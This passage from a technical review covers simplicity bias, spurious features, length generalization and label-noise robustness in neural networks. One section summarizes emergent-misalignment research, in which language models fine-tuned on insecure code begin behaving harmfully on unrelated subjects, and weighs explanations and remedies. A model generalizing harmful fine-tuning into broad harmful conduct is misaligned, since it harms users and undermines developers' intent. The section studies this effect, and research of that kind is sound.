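| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 96.87 → 97.02 | 91.60 → 92.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 98.12 → 98.04 | 93.90 → 94.70 |
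| ResNet-50 | iWildCam | 42.47 → 46.20 | 27.41 → 27.01 |
| ResNet-101 | iWildCam | 44.39 → 48.02 | 27.47 → 30.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | iWildCam | 45.84 → 44.29 | 24.70 → 26.63 |

All three models improved on CIFAR-10.1, and ResNet-50 improved more there than it did in distribution. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 also rose, from 86.00% to 87.15%. These gains are small, but they favour a somewhat stronger bias.

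The iWildCam results do not support Chang and colleagues' more general conclusion that a stronger bias can consistently improve both in-distribution and OOD performance. ResNet-50's average score rose from 34.94 to 36.61, but only because its in-distribution score improved. Its OOD score fell slightly. At β = 0.8, the OOD score was 28.02, a little above the original. A stronger bias raised the transformer's OOD score to 26.63, but so did a weaker one, with a normalization scale of 1.2. The transformer's best average also came from a weaker bias. The tables do not give error bars, so these differences are hard to interpret.

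When Chang and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, fog and similar effects, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 79.70% at β = 1 to 81.25% at β = 0.8, then fell to 78.63% at β = 0.7. The β = 0.7 model, which had done best on CIFAR-10.1, was more accurate than the original model on blurred images, but its accuracy on one type of noise fell from 38.64% to 26.22%.

The same model was also more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The PGD attack uses the classifier's gradients to choose these changes. Under this attack, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.21% at β = 1 to 26.59% at β = 0.7. The transformer showed the same pattern, with its accuracy under PGD rising from 21.72% to 32.54% when its bias was weakened. Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting such attacks requires a more complex decision boundary.

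Part of the drop may instead occur because smoother networks give an attacker more useful gradients. Chang and colleagues also tested ResNet-101 on altered images created with ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 55.30% on images created with the original ResNet-50 and 53.54% on images created with the smoother one. ResNet-101 was the same in both tests, so the smoother network produced slightly more effective attacks. This difference is much smaller than the drop in ResNet-50's own accuracy, but it suggests that the drop does not measure the effect of simplicity alone.

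Chang and colleagues also tested smoothing the ReLUs without retraining. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.4% to 73.5%, and ResNet-101's accuracy on a set of medical images rose from 56.1% to 61.5%. On several other datasets, the original ReLU did best or smoothing added only a few tenths of a point. This comparison could not have shown a loss, because Chang and colleagues reported the best β for each dataset and included β = 1, the original ReLU, among the options.

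### Removing the feature that the bias favours

Instead of changing the network, one can remove the spurious feature it would use. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can lower accuracy even when the core features completely determine the label, because removing an input also changes which solution is simplest.

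Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a label y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. A spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The training set contains a single point, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it gives no information about the effect of z₂. Among the linear rules that fit this point, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is one form of simplicity bias.

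Without s, the learner has to give z₁ a weight of 2, and it gives z₂ a weight of 0, so the squared weights sum to 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which also predicts 2 but reduces the sum to 2. Since s contains αz₂, this rule is equivalent to 2z₁ + αz₂, so it depends on z₂ through s, although z₂ never varied in training.

Suppose the test example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, so the correct answer is 4. If α = 1.5, then s = 2.5. The rule that uses s predicts 3.5, and the rule without it predicts 2, so removing the spurious feature makes the error four times as large. If α = −1, then s = 0 and the rule that uses s predicts 1, so removing s reduces the error from 3 to 2. In this example, removing s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, because the indirect weight on z₂ is then closer than zero to the true weight of 2.

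Khani and Liang derive a general condition for linear models. Let θ be the true weights of the core features in the label, and β their weights in s. When the training data cover only some of the features, the learner gives s the weight

w = (θ · β) / (1 + β · β)

where both products count only the features that vary in the training data. The learner therefore carries over the relation between θ and β from the features it has seen to those it has not. Removing s does harm if this relation is similar in the unseen part, and helps if it is very different. The training data cannot reveal which is the case. Khani and Liang prove that even a balanced dataset, in which s and the label are statistically independent, does not guarantee that removal is safe.

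Removing one spurious feature can also make a learner depend more on another. In an example with two spurious features, each had a weight of 2/3, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1.

An experiment on real data showed why average accuracy should be considered separately from accuracy under a shift. Khani and Liang trained small networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version received only the photograph, and the other also received an input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings.

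| Group | Share of test data (%) | Accuracy with the earring input (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the earring input lowered average in-distribution accuracy by one percentage point, because it lowered accuracy on the two groups in which earrings and lipstick go together, which make up about two thirds of the data. It raised accuracy on the other two groups, in which the correlation fails. If a shift made all four groups equally common, removing the input would raise average accuracy from about 73.3% to about 77.6%.

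In a similar test with pairs of digits, the gap between the two kinds of network shrank as the training set grew. More examples leave fewer features unseen, so the learner has less to infer.

Khani and Liang also found a way to keep most of the in-distribution benefit. They used the network with the earring input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without that input on the original and new labels. This network's average accuracy was 83.2%, and its accuracy for people wearing only earrings was 58.7%. The method requires earring information for many additional photographs, but not their correct lipstick labels.

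### Training networks to differ

Removing a spurious feature requires knowing what it is. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues avoid this requirement by training many networks together and penalizing similarity between them. For each training example, they compute how a network's highest score would change if each input value changed slightly. The penalty is large when these changes are similar for two networks. Since the solution that networks learn by default is among the simplest, networks that move away from it have to use more complex features.

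In the collages of four pictures, ordinary networks used only the digit. Each picture was learned by at least one of the networks trained to differ, but none of these networks was as accurate as one trained on data where only that picture predicted the label. The first column of figures below gives the accuracy of these comparison networks.

| Picture | Only this picture predictive (%) | Best of 32 networks trained to differ (%) | Best of 96 (%) |
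|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| House number | 89.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| Clothing | 77.4 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 68.7 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

Among 32 networks trained for diversity, the one that did best on the digit still scored about four percentage points below an ordinary network. The best networks on the other pictures scored about eight points below what was possible. Larger collections narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it. Most networks also did well on only one of the four tests, so a network that had learned the clothing would usually fail if the digit was the core feature. An ordinary network reliably depends on the simplest feature, but a network picked at random after diversity training may therefore depend on some other feature that is hard to predict.

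The gain depends on picking the right network, which requires information beyond the training data because all the networks fit that data. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small set of OOD examples or having an expert inspect which parts of the image each network responds to. In their experiments, they reported the network with the highest accuracy on the OOD test images, so their results show the best accuracy that any method of selecting among these networks could achieve.

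On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained 64 networks on three of the styles and tested them on the fourth, for each style in turn. Without diversity training, a randomly chosen network had an average accuracy of 82.0%, and the best one 82.9%. With it, these figures rose to 82.9% and 84.2%. Diversity training therefore helped slightly even without selection, but more than half of the total gain of 2.2 points came from using the test images to choose the best network.

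A network selected for its performance on the test images may have done well by chance. Teney and colleagues therefore took the network from each collection that had done best on paintings and tested how well it detected horses and people in a different dataset of photographs. The network from the diverse collection had an AUC of 79.66%, compared with 74.57% for the one from the ordinary collection, so its advantage was not limited to the images used to select it.

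On a dataset of human activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice instead of rock, the average network also improved, from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the best one improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. The researchers explain that more complex features happened to be the right ones here and stress that this is not a general benefit of their method. On PACS, the penalty made the networks' OOD accuracy vary much more, and some networks became worse.

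*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes using a general assumption instead of examples from the new distribution. It argues that a difficult problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so one should distrust any simple solution that appears to work. One of its methods uses a very low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If such a network does well on a hard task, it has probably found a spurious feature. But this assumption leads to the wrong choice when the core feature is the simple one. In Murali and colleagues' images, the core feature is a digit and the spurious feature is a photograph. A small network would succeed by using the digit, and a learner that distrusted its solution would use the photograph instead.

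## Tests on inputs outside the training range

A learner biased towards simple rules and one biased against them can agree on every training example, so finding out which rule each has learned requires testing them on a new kind of input. Logic, arithmetic and grammar suit such tests because an experimenter can write down the competing rules exactly and leave a class of inputs out of training. Ge and colleagues, for example, held out combinations of colour, size and background.

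### Polynomials of the lowest degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. For example, a majority vote among three voters equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 and has degree 3. An interpolator is a function that gives the right label for every training input. Abbe and colleagues compare interpolators by adding up the squared coefficients of the products of each degree. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest total at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down, and so on until exactly one remains.

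Suppose a learner has three input variables, each 1 or −1, and x₁ is always 1 in training. The training data include all four combinations of x₂ and x₃, and each label is the product x₂x₃. The rule x₁x₂x₃ also fits these labels because x₁ is always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₂x₃, which has degree 2 instead of 3. Each of the four unseen inputs, where x₁ = −1, could have either label, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the training data. How well x₂x₃ predicts the labels of the unseen inputs depends on which of the 16 rules produced them.

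| Rule that produced the labels | Correct label when x₁ = −1 | Unseen inputs that x₂x₃ gets right |
|---|---|---|
| x₂x₃ | x₂x₃ | 4 of 4 |
| x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1, otherwise x₂ | x₂ | 2 of 4 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | −x₂x₃ | 0 of 4 |

Averaged over all 16 rules, x₂x₃ predicts half of the unseen labels correctly, as would any other guess. A preference for low degree determines which rule the learner adopts. Whether that rule is the intended one depends on how the labels were generated, which cannot be determined from the training data.

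Abbe and colleagues prove that some networks are biased toward low-degree functions. One is the random features model, which keeps its random initial hidden-layer weights and trains only the output weights. Gradient descent from zero output weights finds the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared output weights. With d inputs, a function of degree k needs a sum of at least order d^k, so each extra input in a product multiplies the required sum by about d. As the numbers of hidden units and inputs grow, the model approaches the minimum-degree interpolator if the function depends on only a few inputs and the activation function is suitable. The bias is weaker with ReLUs. If the activation function squares its input, the model does not favor single inputs over products of two.

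Transformers with 15 inputs also learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator, while ordinary fully connected networks learned a mixture of the low-degree and high-degree solutions. In the voting example, suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 2. If voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes 1, it outputs 1, although the majority is −1.

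The preference can disappear when nearly every input matters. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the product of four inputs, one of which was fixed at 1. With no other inputs, the transformer almost recovered the full product, but when they added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the product of the three inputs that varied. A transformer with only the three inputs in the worked example might therefore not learn x₂x₃.

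The architecture also affects which rule a network learns. In a transformer with causal attention, each position only uses information from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained one without position markers on x₀x₁, the product of the first two of 16 inputs, with x₀ frozen at 1. On average it learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. When x₀ is −1, this equals −0.10x₁, which is close to zero, while the low-degree rule gives x₁ and the target gives −x₁. For most other placements of the two inputs, the same kind of network learned the low-degree rule.

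### Inputs longer than those in training

Length generalization is performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. Abbe and colleagues connect it to degree through parity, the product of an input's coordinates, by treating the number of −1s as the length. In an example with three coordinates, the training data contains only the four inputs with at most one −1. The label is 1 if there are no −1s and −1 if there is one. The minimum-degree interpolator of these inputs is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. With two −1s it gives −3 where the correct answer is 1, and with three it gives −5 where the correct answer is −1.

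The minimum-degree interpolator's error grows quickly with input length. If the training inputs have k entries, at most r of them −1, its squared error exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). For 15 entries and at most six −1s, this is 3,003², or about nine million. The trained networks were not required to find the minimum-degree solution, but a fully connected network put less weight on the product of all the entries, and more on smaller products, as Abbe and colleagues lowered the limit on −1s in training.

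Degree does not always predict what a transformer learns, however. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to output 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so any zero was among the first 15. A minimum-degree interpolator never depends on an input that is constant in training, as *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) also proves. It would ignore the last five bits and reach only 50% accuracy on a test in which half the examples had a zero there, but the transformer reached 100%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a transformer can more easily look for a zero anywhere than only among the first 15 bits, and they note that the result does not hold for fully connected networks. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case,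 since all 20 inputs affect the answer.

### Programs that suit a transformer

Zhou and colleagues propose a measure of simplicity designed for transformers. RASP is a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP program can process each symbol separately and gather information from other positions, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a restricted version that Zhou and colleagues intended to be learnable. It uses only small whole numbers, and its programs can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one but cannot do other arithmetic with positions.

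Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One transformer can represent the correct rule for inputs of every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express that rule.
- The training data are varied enough to exclude every shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

The last condition covers shortcuts. For example, a network trained to count using sequences of a single length did not generalize to other lengths at all.

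Copying a sequence can be easy or hard in RASP-L, depending on how symbols repeat. If no symbol repeats, a program can find the latest copied symbol in the original and output the one after it. If the sequence contains only two different symbols, each appears many times, so the program must keep track of exact positions, which RASP-L does not allow. The table gives the share of test sequences with an entirely correct output.

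| Task | Short RASP-L program known | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Near perfect up to length 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median of 50% at length 60 |
| Copy without repeated symbols | Yes | 40 | 100% at length 50 |
| Copy with only two symbols | No | Various | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | Various | No better than chance with five extra symbols |
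| Find the parity | No | Various | No better than chance with five extra symbols |
| Add, with position labels and the answer reversed | Yes | Over 40 | 100% at length 50 in most runs |
| Find the parity, with position labels and written steps | Yes | 40 | 100% at length 50 in all runs |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the conjecture, because Zhou and colleagues changed the format of a hard task so that a short program could solve it. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from the far end. Writing the answer backwards lets each step use the digit just before it. Labels such as "a" and "b" show which digits belong together. Networks given the labels but not the reversal failed on sums with carries longer than any in training, but succeeded once the training data included many long carries, as the condition on variety predicts.

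Written intermediate steps could also hurt performance. For the most-frequent-symbol task, Zhou and colleagues added steps that would seem natural to a person but require a more complex RASP-L program. Networks trained with these steps learned more slowly and generalized worse. If extra steps always helped, the networks would have learned faster and generalized better.

The conjecture is weakened because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also cannot compute the shortest program that fits a given training set, or predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will generalize. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises the further doubt that a task with a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together.

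### A proof for an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their language, C-RASP, has precise rules for counting the positions that satisfy a condition and comparing the counts. A program can use a position only through a repeating pattern, such as whether it is odd or even, or its distance from nearby positions.

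For each length n, the learner in the theorem considers transformers that can read up to n symbols and that match the correct function on all inputs up to length n/2. It picks one whose complexity R is within 1/n of the lowest possible among these. R adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends on position. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all large enough n, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n.

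In the proof, a program that works at every length keeps the lowest possible R below a fixed bound for every n. Only finitely many algorithms stay below that bound, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so increasing the length of the training inputs eventually rules out all the wrong ones. As in Ge and colleagues' constant-gap theorem, the guarantee comes from assuming that the correct rule is simple by the learner's own measure. It gives no estimate of the length at which success begins, and it requires perfect knowledge of the shorter inputs and a penalty that standard training does not include.

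Huang and colleagues also prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. In a transformer of the permitted kind, the second half of an input of length 2N can receive only about log N bits of information about the first half. Copying an arbitrary string of N binary symbols requires N bits, but log N only doubles when N grows from a thousand to a million. These transformers therefore cannot copy arbitrary strings or add numbers at every length, which is consistent with the failures Zhou and colleagues reported.

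Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded and failed as the theory predicted. The researchers also tested 17 sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the sets and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. However, the researchers chose the network settings by performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols, so the choice was based partly on inputs longer than those used in training.

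One of the failures shows how much "simple" depends on the learner. The task is to check whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". A two-state machine can do this, and recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, did well on all 17 sets. A task with a short description in some other language can still be hard for a standard network, as with the modular additions for which Teney and colleagues learned new activation functions. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture by repeating the same layers more often on harder inputs, and reports better length generalization than its baselines.

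### Grammatical structure or word order

In English, two rules could turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move "does" here, but they give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

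Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch on questions that fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, then tested them on sentences for which the rules give different answers. They did the same for four related tasks and compared five training objectives. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word from the words before it, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. On English questions, networks trained this way chose the right first word in about 75% of test sentences, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. A network that follows the linear rule would score 0%. The difference in training objective probably explains why *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found a strong preference for the linear rule, since that work trained networks only to produce the output sentence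 from the input sentence.

The difference between objectives resembles the one in the pneumonia example, where a learner that had to predict only the label could ignore the causal model of the whole dataset. Moving the first auxiliary is surely the simpler rule if the only task is to form the question. But a language model must also predict the original sentences, including which verbs agree with which nouns, and phrase structure helps with this. The hierarchical rule may then add little to a description that already contains phrase structure.

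To test this idea, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars for a simpler task, choosing "swims" or "swim" after a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks". They scored each grammar by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. The prior is lower for grammars with more categories and rules. The logarithms of these two probabilities are added, as in two-part description length, and values closer to zero are better. One of the grammars is hierarchical. A regular grammar builds sentences from left to right and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, a flat grammar lists every sentence pattern, and a one-state grammar lets any kind of word follow any other.

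| Grammar | Log prior, 120 patterns | Log fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best total score because it is simpler, although the regular grammar fits the data slightly better. Transformers trained on these patterns chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly 100% of the time. With only 12 patterns, the one-state grammar scores best, and the transformers favored neither rule. More varied data seems to have led the transformers to learn the hierarchical rule.

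The comparison depends on how the data are counted. Ahuja and colleagues follow earlier work in counting each pattern once, so that the grammars describe structure rather than word frequencies, but the transformers were trained on 50,000 sentences. With 120 patterns, counting every sentence separately would give fit about 417 times as much weight, and the flat grammar would score better. The result is good evidence that the hierarchical grammar is the most economical account of the patterns, but weaker evidence that the transformers adopted it for that reason, particularly as there were only two datasets.

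Inside the network, the simpler rule coexisted with the other one. Partway through training on English questions, one network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test sentences. By switching off some of its attention heads, Ahuja and colleagues obtained one subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule and another that never did. They could still find both late in training. When they added 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

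### Solving puzzles by compression

Most of these networks favour short descriptions only as a side effect of training. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) make description length the explicit objective. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids, coloured according to a shared hidden rule, and the solver must produce the output for a new input grid. Their system, CompressARC, trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle, with no other training data.

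The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into probabilities for the colour of every cell, including the missing output. Training minimizes the bits needed to specify z plus the bits needed to correct the network's predictions of the known cells. The missing cells add no bits to this total, so the network fills them with whatever follows from the shortest description of the known cells. The objective treats the description length of the weights as fixed, so it only approximates the full description length.

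In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their position in the grid. After training, only four of the 18 parts of z still held information. They encoded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction, much as a person might state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the public training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on internet-scale data, had already scored 87.5% on a different, semi-private set. CompressARC is therefore far from the best solver, but it shows how much a preference for short descriptions can extract from a few examples.

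Liao and Gu built part of that preference into the network. They designed it so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference by default, and they used the training puzzles to improve the design. The standard image network lacked both this architecture and the compression objective, so the gap between 0.75% and 20% does not show how much each contributed. The system also fails when its built-in operations do not suit the rule. For example, it can extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one.

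### When the broader rule is the unwanted one

In the tasks so far, the experimenter usually hoped for the broader rule. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can produce a broad rule that nobody wanted. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) describes how language models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data can become broadly misaligned and behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too. Experts surveyed before the original finding was published had not expected this.

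At least two rules fit a dataset of insecure code: write insecure code but otherwise behave well, or behave harmfully in general. A pretrained model may already represent harmful behaviour as a single pattern, and learning the general rule would then only require strengthening that pattern. The narrow rule would be longer because it must also specify when the pattern applies. Someone who looks only at the dataset might still expect the narrow rule.

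Some evidence suggests that the general change is small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 14 billion parameters by adding rank-1 adapters to nine layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. But a small adapter might also encode the narrow rule, so this result does not show that the general rule is simpler.

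A direct test must compare a narrow and a general solution that fit the same harmful data. Two useful measures are efficiency, the loss a solution reaches for a given size of weight change, and stability, how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. If the general solution does better on both, that could explain why training favors it, regardless of anyone's intentions. Why models learn the general solution remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues among those that attribute it to the training process. Other researchers attribute it to a harmful persona already latent in the model, or to the intent that the data imply. These accounts may overlap, since a latent persona could make the general rule easier to learn.

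*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that the effect is easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on insecure code had made a model misaligned, fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers were on a different subject. Correct answers on another subject fit the narrow rule but not the general one, so they distinguish the two rules in a way the original dataset did not, much like the 10,000 sentences that Ahuja and colleagues added. The paper cautions that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misaligned behaviour.

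## Learning from wrong labels

Every example in the insecure-code dataset fitted both the narrow and the broad rule. Many other datasets contain wrong labels, so no sensible rule fits all of them. Training a network on such labels and testing it on correct ones is also a distribution shift, because the inputs are of the same kind but their relation to the labels has changed. In this case, the simple pattern is usually the one researchers want the network to learn.

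Suppose ten of the thousand cow photographs have wrong labels by accident, and a 100-bit rule recognizes the cows in all thousand. Identifying the ten exceptions takes about 88 bits, whether they are listed separately or encoded in the model, so memorizing them saves no bits. But standard training only lowers the training loss, without counting these bits, and a large network can lower the loss further by memorizing the mistakes. Whether the mistakes do harm then depends on what the network learns first and when training stops.

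### Shared and scattered directions

When a linear model is trained on squared error, each example changes the weights in proportion to its input times its current error. Suppose each of 100 photographs is described by 101 numbers. One number is shared by all the photographs, and is 1 if the photograph shows a cow and −1 if it does not. Each of the other 100 is private to a different photograph, and is 1 for that photograph and 0 for the rest. The labels are also 1 and −1, but 20 of them are wrong. All weights start at zero, and the model takes gradient steps of size 0.01 on half the sum of the squared errors.

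In the first step, the 80 correct labels push the shared weight up and the 20 wrong ones push it down, so it moves by 0.01 × (80 − 20) = 0.6. Each private weight moves by only 0.01, because only one photograph affects it. After this step, the model assigns all 100 photographs to their true class, including the mislabelled ones. Its error is 0.39 on each correct label and 1.59 on each wrong one. The opposing pushes on the shared weight therefore almost cancel (31.2 against 31.8), while the private weights keep growing. From the 47th step on, the model gives the 20 mislabelled photographs their wrong labels.

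In this example, memorizing training images does not change the predictions for new photographs, because new photographs have none of the private numbers. In a real network the directions overlap, so memorizing one image can change the predictions for others.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that a linear classifier goes through the same stages when its inputs come from two tight Gaussian clusters and have slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples. At first the classifier predicts the true labels of the mislabelled examples more accurately, but it eventually memorizes every wrong label. The early and late classifiers are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, since each has a single linear boundary, but they differ in that many examples support the early one.

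Gu and Tresp (2019) provide some evidence in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* that the same holds for deep networks. They compared what different networks had learned and concluded that there is one way to learn true labels but many ways to memorize random ones.

### A guarantee for early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted all its data. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that it can remove the effect of wrong labels entirely, under these assumptions:

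- The inputs have length 1 and form K clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance ε of its cluster's centre, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes are at least δ apart.
- In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels is wrong, and ρ is no more than δ/8.
- The network has one wide hidden layer with a smooth activation function. Gradient descent on the squared error changes only the hidden layer's weights.

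With high probability, after a number of steps that does not grow with dataset size, the network's output is closest to the true label for every input within ε of a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the theorem allows 25% of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. In a cluster of 100 examples whose true label is 1, the average label is then (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5, which is closer to 1 than to −1. A network that has learned only one value for the whole cluster therefore picks the right class. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the limit is only about 2.8%.

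The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong, as long as no cluster contains too many of them. But if people mislabel mostly one kind of picture, that kind's cluster could exceed the limit even when wrong labels are rare overall.

Li and colleagues also prove that a network must move far from its starting weights to memorize wrong labels. If two inputs are within ε of each other but have labels at least δ apart, the distance the network must move to fit both grows in proportion to δ/ε. The closer a mislabelled example is to correctly labelled ones, the further the network has to move to fit it.

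The proof assumes that a few directions in weight space affect the predictions much more than the rest, and that the true labels lie mostly along those directions. Li and colleagues checked the first assumption on 10,000 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, using a network with about 270,000 weights. Only 10 to 20 directions had more than a tenth of the strongest direction's effect.

In practice, early stopping works with far more label noise than the theorem allows. Li and colleagues gave half of the MNIST training images a random label, which was wrong about nine times in ten. A network stopped early still assigned nearly 100% of the training images to their true class. After 200 epochs (passes through the data), the same kind of network had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on the true labels had dropped.

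### Real and random data

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or random inputs. They trained a network on each dataset for one epoch, from 100 random starts. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, how often it got each example right varied no more than chance would produce. This suggests that the real examples the network learned quickly share patterns, while random inputs have to be learned one at a time.

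They also measured the complexity of the learned functions as the share of examples where a tiny change to the input could change the predicted class. This share rose during training and was higher for random data. When 20% to 80% of the training labels were random, accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set. It then fell while the measured complexity rose sharply. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

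Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more hidden units to reach their best validation accuracy on MNIST with noisy examples than on clean data. This does not fit the idea that noisy data call for a smaller network. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise in a way that interferes less with the real pattern. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, they found no relation between network size and accuracy.

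### Early-learning regularization

Stopping early also ends learning from the correct labels. Liu and colleagues therefore let training continue but add a term that holds the network to its early predictions. For each example, they keep a running average t of the probabilities the network has predicted so far. If p is the current prediction, the method minimizes the average of

cross-entropy loss + λ × log(1 − p · t)

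where p · t is the sum, over the classes, of the products of the two probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose a photograph of a cow is labeled "no cow", and the network has so far given "cow" a probability of 0.9. If the network switched to giving "no cow" a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss would fall by 2.20, from 2.30 to 0.11. But p · t would also fall, from 0.82 to 0.18, which would raise log(1 − p · t) by 1.52. With λ = 3, the added term would rise by 4.55, so memorizing the wrong label would increase the total loss.

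Liu and colleagues tested the method with several image classifiers, and the results below are for ResNet-34. In most of these tests, they replaced a share of the labels with random classes. In the "class-dependent" test, the wrong label depended on the true class.

| Label noise | CIFAR-10, standard training (%) | CIFAR-10, early-learning regularization (%) | CIFAR-100, standard training (%) | CIFAR-100, early-learning regularization (%) |
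|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 86.98 | 91.16 | 58.72 | 74.21 |
| 40% random | 81.88 | 89.15 | 48.20 | 68.28 |
| 60% random | 74.14 | 86.12 | 37.41 | 59.28 |
| 80% random | 53.82 | 73.86 | 18.10 | 29.78 |
| 40% class-dependent | 80.11 | 90.12 | 42.74 | 73.26 |

In the 40% random case, the network trained the standard way first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then memorized their wrong labels. The added term prevented this memorization.

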